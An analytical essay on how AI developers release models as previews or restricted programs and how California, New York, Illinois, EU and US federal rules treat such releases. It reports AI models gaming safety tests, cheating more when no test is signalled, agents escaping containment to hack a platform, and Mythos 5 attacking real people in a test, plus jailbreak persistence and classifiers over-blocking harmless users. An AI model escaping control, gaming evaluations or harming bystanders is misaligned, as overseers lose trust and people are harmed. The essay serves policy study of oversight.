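In October, Anthropic made Project Glasswing part of a wider program with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Restricted access is therefore now a lasting arrangement at Anthropic, alongside a public version of each model with more safeguards.

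### What the restricted periods taught

Anthropic had said that its findings from Mythos Preview would shape later releases and their safeguards. It used the two months after April to build Fable 5's classifiers, so the restriction gave it useful time. It is less clear how much the partners' use of the model contributed. They were vetted defenders doing permitted work, so their experience could show how useful the model was but not how criminals would try to get around its safeguards. Anthropic learned that mainly from people it had asked to attack the safeguards.

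The partners' clearest lesson was that finding flaws had become much easier than repairing them, and Anthropic published this within the promised 90 days. But its June 2 post gave how many flaws partners had found, not how many they had repaired, which would have better shown whether the program was making software safer.

Anthropic also became more cautious about biology. In April it judged that the risk of Mythos Preview helping someone create new biological weapons would remain low even after a general release. In June it made Fable 5 hand over most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models outperformed specialist software at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy. This finding came from Anthropic's tests, not from the Glasswing partners, so the company could have made it without releasing the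 model.

A developer can't measure how often its classifiers will raise false alarms in ordinary use by running a small preview with security teams. Those teams look for software flaws all day, so they would trigger the classifiers far more often than the public would. Suppose the public starts a million sessions with Fable 5, 100 of them are malicious, and the classifiers intervene in 5%, or 50,000. Even if the classifiers catch every malicious session, 99.8% of the interventions affect harmless users. The number of malicious sessions is only a guess, but that share would be high under any realistic assumption.

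OpenAI said it would use its preview to learn whether the safeguards let legitimate users do normal work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), as updated on July 9, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would hinder some harmless users and gave them an easy way to retry with a weaker model. But the card's opening summary doesn't include how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work during the preview, so readers can't tell how much of the tenfold increase is better protection and how much is more false alarms.

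The Fable 5 case also shows why monitoring has to continue after a fix. If a safeguard blocks a technique 99% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Even so, a developer that keeps records can notice the 100 attempts, which is a good argument for the 30-day retention rule.

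After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, regardless of its other scores.

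A shared scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious the problem was. But Amazon's technique would probably get a very low rating, and Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute in which it had argued that the technique was not serious. The scale also measures danger relative to tools already available, so if every developer releases stronger models, the same jailbreak will get a lower rating each year even though it can do just as much harm. Anthropic can fairly reply that blocking one model achieves little when attackers can use another, but that argument also gives each developer an excuse to match the least careful one.

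### The debate over restricted access

Restricted access is unequal because some of the world's richest companies could use Mythos Preview to protect their systems, while a small hospital or a town's water company could not. Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on, so that repairs would benefit people outside the program. It estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

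This is a good defense of the order in which organizations got access, but it does not solve the problem of limited access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted or invited only about 200 organizations. Each month of restriction also does harm if, as the company predicted, other developers will have similar models within six to 12 months and may release them without safeguards.

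Another complaint is that withholding a model is good advertising. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, though he accepted that there was "some truth to it". Mowshowitz thinks a false alarm is unlikely, because Anthropic had demonstrated real flaws and won the cooperation of the largest technology and security companies, and any deception would soon have backfired. Amazon is not neutral, since it is also a major backer of Anthropic. But the claims seem broadly true, even if they may also be good for business.

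A restricted release also leaves fewer people who can contradict the developer. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government bodies, but it chose the testers and wrote the report. Its reports are unusually candid, but researchers still forced it to change the hidden limit in Fable 5 within two days of the public launch. A similar limit in a restricted model might have lasted much longer. Mowshowitz adds that even thorough testing could miss a model that had learned in training to look well behaved.

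Specialist models do not always come with a large report. According to The Next Web, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a later model for security work, and planned to publish the system card afterwards.

The most serious objection is to officials choosing a company's customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company who gets access", with no law or oversight. OpenAI agreed to the government's request as the quickest route to a wide release, but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was not sustainable. The models became generally available in less than two weeks.

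A government agency should be allowed to test models before release, but officials should not pick the customers unless they follow published criteria and applicants can appeal. Someone has to choose the first users, and Anthropic chose its partners privately too, but an organization that one developer turns down may be able to go to a competitor, whereas a government can shut it out of every leading American model at once. Officials also have more opportunity to reward friends and punish critics, and Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a national security risk.

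## When a preview counts as a release under AI law

Calling a model a preview does not exempt its developer from the new AI laws. In California and the European Union, the main duties begin when outsiders first get a model to use, and laws with the same trigger take effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027. But all of these laws make an exception for testing, and a developer can try to pass off a preview as a test. The US has no comparable federal law. In 2026 the federal government relied on voluntary agreements, requests to companies and, once, export controls.

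### What "deploy" means in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

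The most important duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as making the model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", but excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". The definition does not depend on how many people get access, what they pay, or whether the developer thinks the model is finished.

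The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarize how it assessed catastrophic risks, what it found, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card or system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

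"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply without reporting how often a preview gives dangerous medical advice.

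### Open previews, red-team tests and partner programs

An open preview is a deployment on any natural reading of the word. SB 53 was not yet law when Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025. If it had been, and if the model was above the law's computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a report on the first day. The first model card came out after that and gave no results for dangerous capabilities, so it would have been both late and incomplete.

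Google might have replied that it released the model mainly to collect feedback. SB 53 does not define "primary purpose". The wording seems to refer to the developer's purpose in giving access, and a developer can write a suitable purpose into its terms. OpenAI's terms already offer previews for testing and evaluation. But a court would probably look at how people used the model. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an email is not evaluating it, even if the developer learns something from the conversation. The argument is even weaker if the developer charges for access and tells customers they may use the preview in their products.

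Red-team testing is the clearest case for the exception. The testers who attacked Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch had access to the model so they could find its faults. Without the exception, a developer would have to publish its safety report before outside testers had produced any results to include in it.

Partner programs are harder to classify. Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software, so they were evaluating the software rather than the model. Anthropic also learned about the model from them, but this was hardly the main purpose of a program it had presented as a defense against cyberattacks. If the model was above the threshold, giving it to these partners was a deployment.

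Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when Anthropic published its system card. The exception covered this use if the partners were mainly trying out the model, but the system card was arguably late if they were already searching for flaws in their own software. The public cannot easily tell which was the case, because a developer does not have to announce that it is relying on the exception.

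A similar question arises with GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security model that OpenAI introduced before publishing a system card. If it was a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model, and customers were using it for real work, California required OpenAI to publish the report by the day they got access. OpenAI partly determines whether the modifications count as substantial, because each large developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides this.

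A developer that updates a preview every few weeks could treat each update as minor, even if the model ends up very different from the one in the report. When the developer removes the preview label, it does not have to issue a new report unless it has also substantially changed the model.

### Duties that begin before release

Some of SB 53's duties do not depend on deployment, so a developer must meet them even if every outside user is a tester.

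| What the developer has done | What it owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a frontier model, or started to | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The same, as a large developer | A published safety framework, which it must follow | Review at least once a year |
| Assessed catastrophic risk from its own internal use, as a large developer | A confidential summary for the state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
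| Deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model | A transparency report | Before deployment or at the same time |

The safety framework could be the strictest of these duties, because a large developer breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. If it promises to finish certain tests before any outsider gets access, it has to finish them before a preview too. But the developer decides what to promise. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, points out that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid releasing a model that has catastrophic risks. California has set no evidence threshold. The developer must report the results of its assessments, but one with a weak framework may have little to report.

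The penalties are also small. Only the state attorney general can sue, only large developers can be fined, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which CMS calls "hardly a major disincentive". That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company making just above $500 million. For the biggest developers it is too small to matter, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

### Incidents below the reporting threshold

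*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes the first big test of the duty to report incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

The theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. Harm on the scale of a catastrophe also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and even then the behavior must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

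A preview is useful because it can reveal faults before they do great harm, and nearly all such faults will fall below this threshold. Developers may report less serious incidents voluntarily, but the state would learn much more if they had to report near misses, such as a break-in that injured nobody. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, similarly concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

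Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries of them, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), so users of a preview may never learn that it was involved in an incident.

The scope is narrow because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after heavy opposition from industry. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower one was a mistake. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The newer state laws dropped this requirement, and none of them requires a developer to withdraw a preview that turns out to be dangerous.

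### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced the text in 2026. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The table draws on the bills and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

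| State | In force | Deadline for most incident reports | Maximum penalty | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Not required by SB 53 |
| New York | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not required |
| Illinois | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Every year |

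The shorter deadline is an improvement. A widely used preview can have millions of conversations in 15 days, so a state that wants to respond to a dangerous fault needs to hear about it sooner. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that monitors its preview poorly may reach that point late or not at all.

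New York defines "deploy" in the same words as California. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, so even a model that only the company's staff use can trigger this duty. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so a regulator would learn little from it about a preview's risks. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration has opened, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17.

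New York's law also applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (DLA Piper, 2026). A restricted preview with no connection to New York could fall outside the law, but an ordinary public preview could not.

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed may widen the testing exception slightly, because it exempts access for "researching" a model as well as for developing or evaluating it. Even so, calling a release a "research preview" would not be enough. Users' access has to be mainly for research on the model itself, rather than for other research, such as a security team using the model to look for flaws in a web browser.

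Of the three states, only Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers. The auditor must check whether the company complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and can see unredacted documents. This should make the testing exception harder to misuse, since an auditor could compare what a company called a test with what its customers did. The company must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

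The other two states may follow. California has adopted laws on independent AI audits and assessments, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In New York, a proposed second version of the RAISE Act would require independent audits and let regulators scrutinize how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

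A developer can avoid all three laws much more reliably by training with less computing power than by calling a model a preview. If it trains an equally capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, it owes no transparency report, whatever it calls the model. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition. The definition will need updating because a fixed computing threshold becomes a worse measure of danger as training methods improve.

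### "Placing on the market" in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying the model in the Union for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity. Under Article 3, the supply may be "in return for payment or free of charge", so a free preview counts if it is part of a company's business, as ChatGPT's first release was.

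Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer places a model on the market when, for example, it first offers the model through an API (a connection for other companies' software), a cloud service, or a chatbot on a website. Nearly every open preview reaches users in one of these ways. The Commission also includes some models that never leave the company, if they are essential to a product or service that the company provides to others.

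Only the first supply counts as placing a model on the market, so the duties must be met by the time the preview opens. A developer that waited until general availability to do its safety work would miss that deadline.

The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing because of what it can do, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the rules by training more efficiently. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law.

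Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include Anthropic. According to CMS's summary, a signatory must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks before placing it on the market, and may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. This is closer to an evidence threshold than anything in California's law, although the company still judges its own evidence.

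The signatory then describes its assessment and safeguards in a model report. It must give this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, but can take up to 15 more business days if it acts in good faith and submits an interim report straight away. Under the Code, Google would have had to send the AI Office at least an interim report on Gemini 2.5 Pro when it first released the model.

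The public gets less from this than the AI Office does, because signatories have to publish a summary of the model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California's rule is better for users, since it requires a large developer to publish its summary by the day people get access.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules on these models. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that the three state laws do not grant.

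### Whether Mythos Preview was on the European market

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

CMS suggests that Anthropic could probably have relied on this exclusion for Mythos Preview, and that Project Glasswing, the partner program, was probably not real-world testing. This view has some support. Anthropic had decided not to release the model generally and called the program a research preview. The Act also defines real-world testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, which fits a tool for sorting job applications better than a general-purpose model.

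However, the suggestion is hard to reconcile with the Commission's examples. The exclusion ends when a model is placed on the market, and the examples of this depend on how a model is supplied, with no minimum number of customers. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview on their own software, and Anthropic set a price for use beyond the free credits. This looks like supply for use in the course of a commercial activity.

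Anthropic could argue that the partners were testing the model, but they were doing so on software that millions of people rely on, so the program would resemble a test in real-world conditions. The CMS reading therefore seems too generous.

Anthropic has a better defense based on geography. The Act applies to supply on the EU market, so if no partner in the EU had access in April, Anthropic had not yet placed the model on that market. CMS doubts whether the EU had any authority over the model then, and asks what would happen if a developer blocked a model in the EU but someone used it to attack computers there. In June, Anthropic invited organizations in more than 15 countries. If any of those countries were in the EU, this defense would have become weaker.

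Whether a preview counted as a release made little practical difference in the spring, because the Commission could not yet fine these developers. CMS reports that the EU had largely been left out of discussions about Mythos, and that it was unclear whether the AI Office had been able to examine the model. Similar programs since August carry a real legal risk. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by adding a restricted preview to its list of examples.

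### Real-world tests under Article 60

The AI Act does have a procedure for trying out unfinished AI on real people. Article 60 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. A developer can test such a system before placing it on the market, under conditions that include these:

- A national authority approves the test plan, and the developer registers the test in an EU database.
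- The people taking part give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. (There is an exception for some law enforcement tests.)
- The test lasts no longer than necessary and at most six months, which the developer can extend once by up to six more.
- The developer can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- If there is a serious incident, the developer reports it and fixes the problem at once, or else suspends the test.

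This is the closest equivalent in AI law to the FAA's experimental certificate for aircraft, because the developer does not set its own test limits.

Article 60 does not cover general-purpose models as such, so Google could not have registered Gemini 2.5 Pro under it. The consent requirement, which is workable for a trial with 500 job applicants, would not suit a preview with millions of users, because a company cannot ask everyone who might receive an email that a chatbot helped to write. The time limit would be easier to apply to previews, since it does not require knowing who is affected.

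In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It extends Article 60 to AI in some products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, but does not create an equivalent for general-purpose models.

### Federal reviews in the United States

Mythos Preview led the Trump administration to briefly consider a mandatory review. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying the administration might order a process so that such models are released "after they've been proven safe". The executive order of June 2, 2026 instead set up only a voluntary 30-day review, in which companies can let the government test a model before release. A company that declines breaks no rule, so the order did not need a strict definition of release.

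The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements give the government a chance to find problems early, but do not by themselves give it the power to stop a release.

The administration soon went beyond its voluntary system on June 12, when it issued an export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls depend on who gets access, so calling either model a preview, or saying its users were only testing it, would probably have made no difference.

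The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol at first, and CAISI evaluated the model in the meantime, so the preview in effect became the review period. Under California law, if the model was above the computing threshold, OpenAI deployed it on June 26, when the approved customers got access. For the federal government, the general release on July 9 was the one that mattered. The California date is better for disclosure, because the first customers face the same risks as later ones. Waiting for the later date is reasonable for a review meant to protect the wider public, as long as the first group stays small.

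On September 29 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence.") Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These promises concern how the company is run, so they apply equally to previews and finished models. But as with the White House commitments of 2023, breaking them is not necessarily illegal.

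Congress is considering three stricter proposals, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although CSIS reports that the administration wants Congress to override them.

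The proposals would affect previews in different ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a preview would have no fixed federal standard to meet. The regulator could still block a dangerous model.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Its effect on previews depends on whether opening one counts as a release.
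- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model before any outsider used it. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and a preview can harm third parties as easily as a finished model can.

The definition of release matters most for the MONITOR Act, because approval is the strongest of these requirements and the one developers would have most reason to postpone. If approval were required only at general availability, Google could have offered Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is still a preview, to paying customers since February 2026 without approval. Congress could close this gap by copying California's definition of "deploy", preferably while also requiring developers to tell the regulator whenever they rely on the testing exception.

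## What the cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

The older cases help predict what goes wrong after an early release, but they are less useful for deciding what an AI developer should have to show beforehand. Drug and pesticide suppliers fell behind on the evidence they had promised for reasons that apply equally to AI companies. Unlike a drug, however, an AI model may have no stated use and may behave differently because someone is testing it.

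| Case | Evidence threshold | Label | Limit on exposure | Evidence owed later | What ended provisional status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | Effect on a surrogate that probably predicts a benefit | Note in the prescribing information | Prescription only | Confirmatory trial | FDA conversion or withdrawal |
| Covid-19 antibody tests | Maker's own validation | Notice that the FDA had not reviewed the test | Meant for certified laboratories, not for diagnosis | None at first | New FDA policy after seven weeks |
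| Japanese cell therapies | Safety, and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Conditional, time-limited approval | Term of up to seven years | Data on treated patients | Ministry's decision on a new application |
| US pesticides | No unreasonable harm expected in the meantime | "Conditional", in EPA's database | Registered uses | Listed studies, usually within one to four years | EPA's acceptance of the studies, or cancellation |
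| Experimental aircraft | Condition for safe operation | "Experimental", displayed on board | Stated purpose, assigned test area, few paying passengers | Test flights | Usually nothing; some limits ease after testing |
| Titan | None that OceanGate met | "Experimental", in the waiver | None from a regulator | None | The implosion |
| Tesla's FSD Beta | None set by a regulator | "Beta" | Driver's safety score, until November 2022 | Crash reports | Tesla's change of name |
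| California's driverless cars | Earlier tests and company certifications | Testing or deployment permit | No paid rides during testing | Collision and disengagement reports | The next permit, or suspension |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google's own tests | "Experimental", then "preview" | Developers and subscribers, for four days | Safety report with no fixed deadline | Google's own decision |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own tests | "Research preview" | About 50 organizations, for cybersecurity | Public findings within 90 days | Replacement by Mythos 5 |

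The cases differ most clearly in who decided when provisional status ended, as the last column shows. Regulators decided for drugs, cell therapies and California's driverless cars. Tesla, Google and Anthropic decided for themselves, and none had published a specific test that the product had to pass first.

### Five failures that recur

- **Owed evidence arrives late once sales have begun.** In 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates.
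- **Withdrawal is slow.** The FDA needed 30 months to remove Makena after proposing to do so.
- **Warnings do not replace limits on use.** Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests for diagnosing infections, which the required notice said they could not do.
- **Nobody tracks what is owed.** EPA took more than seven years to notice that two overdue studies of a weedkiller had never arrived.
- **Bystanders are left out.** Tesla's customers chose to use the beta, but the people driving and walking around them did not.

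The first two failures have much the same cause. Before a product goes on sale, a missing study costs the supplier money by delaying the first sale. Once the product is on sale, the supplier is earning revenue that an unfavorable result could end, so even an honest supplier will find it easy to put other work ahead of the study.

Products that cause trouble attract more attention, so a list like this one will make early release look worse than it is. About half of all accelerated approvals became full approvals, and some of those drugs saved many lives. But the figures for late trials and missing pesticide data come from audits of whole programs, so the delays weren't confined to a few scandals.

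### No single use to test

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve the most capable AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft designs. The regulator would authorize training, then draw up a list of safety requirements while the developer trained the model. Before release, the developer would have to show by experiment that the model met each requirement. The paper rates five of 12 practical obstacles, including writing the list of requirements, as "deep", meaning that the scheme cannot succeed without significant further work on them.

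Requirements are easier to write for a drug than for a general-purpose AI model, because the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease and a trial can recruit people who have it. People can use a general-purpose model to draft a contract, check the dose of a medicine or look for vulnerabilities in a company's network, and good results on one of these tasks are weak evidence of how the model will do on the others. Safety standards normally start from a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a model.

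This objection is strong, but it also applies to drugs to some degree. American doctors may prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA never approved, and regulators still find it worthwhile to have the drug tested for its main use. A developer can likewise test for a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, whatever most people use the model for, but testing can't show that the model is safe in general.

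### No agreed measure of harm

Other industries can state how much risk they accept. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

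AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, such as Google's critical capability levels. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is therefore a kind of surrogate endpoint. Trials made blood pressure a trusted surrogate, but nobody has comparable data linking capability scores to the number of people harmed. The scores also leave out factors that affect the risk, such as how many criminals want to use the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

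*Certified Safe* doubts that precise figures are essential, since a regulator could require developers to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. That may work, but what counts as practicable would be open to much dispute.

Many developers avoid the problem by assessing only how much risk a new model adds relative to a baseline, often an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the latest model after ten releases could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every release passed.

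### Models replaced before a study ends

Clinical trials for a drug can take up to a decade in total, and even accelerated approvals took a median of 3.2 years to convert to full approval. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview after about two months, and by November 2026 the company had reached Mythos 5.2. A three-year study of Mythos Preview would finish long after its partners had switched to newer models.

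However, much of the evidence about a model doesn't take three years to gather. Trials are slow mainly because diseases progress slowly and patients are hard to recruit, while a popular model can have millions of conversations in a day. If it writes insecure code, the developer can find out almost at once. But to study harms that build up gradually, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, researchers would have to follow users over a long time and across several models, and it would be hard to tell which model had caused which harm.

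Rapid replacement could even help a regulator. *Certified Safe* argues that a developer caught breaking the rules would risk slower approval for its next model and could quickly fall behind competitors. Biogen could discontinue Aduhelm and abandon its trial, but an AI company that retires one preview usually wants to release another soon. The threat of delay only works if someone has the power to hold up the next release.

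### Models that suspect a test

Evidence gathered before release is useful only if the model behaves the same way afterwards. This is becoming harder to assume, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models.

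*Certified Safe* compares the general problem of cheating on tests with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests without its developers intending it.

Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of test runs and never in real use, testers will measure a rate of 1.9%, about a fifth of the true rate in real use. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

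The evidence so far doesn't show that models simply behave better when they suspect a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them substantially in the other.

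A small experiment on another model found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In the forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

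The two results may be compatible. The line in the forum experiment both announced a test and hinted at what it measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the purpose was what mattered. The forum result also shows how quickly findings about models can go out of date. Only four days before finding this ability in the new model, the author had written about existing models lacking it.

Developers don't yet report enough for outsiders to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's safety report for Mythos 5.2, which found that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, signs that the model suspected a test were linked to a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made behavior better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because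 a reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether the report's other results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Testers should therefore take bad behavior seriously even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

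All this makes evidence from real use more valuable, which is a good argument for previews, but that evidence may also become harder to collect. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such checks work are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

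### Withdrawing a model within hours

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The company had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining bottles, according to *Certified Safe*.

Anthropic received the government's order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced the same day that it was removing both models for everyone. Anthropic described this as recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. No drug company could do the same with pills already in people's homes.

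A developer that hosts its own model can also log how people use it, and change the model or its safeguards for every user at once. This is the biggest advantage AI regulation could have over drug regulation. So far, developers use these abilities largely as they choose. Ziosi and colleagues report that monitoring after release is mostly voluntary and that developers publicly disclose little about how people use the models. Logs also show only what a model wrote, not what the user did with it.

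Switching a model off is technically easy, but it becomes more disruptive as customers depend more on the model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for every internal tool that might call the two models, including tools that did so indirectly or switched automatically to the newest model. A developer that is unsure about a preview therefore has good reason to act early, before other companies build it into software that people need.

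None of this applies once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. The developer can't see how people use the copies or get them back. Unlike the antibody-test kits that clinics kept after the FDA delisted them, the copies don't run out. Publishing the weights of a "preview" is in practice a permanent release, so the safety evidence should be as good as for a finished model.

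### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

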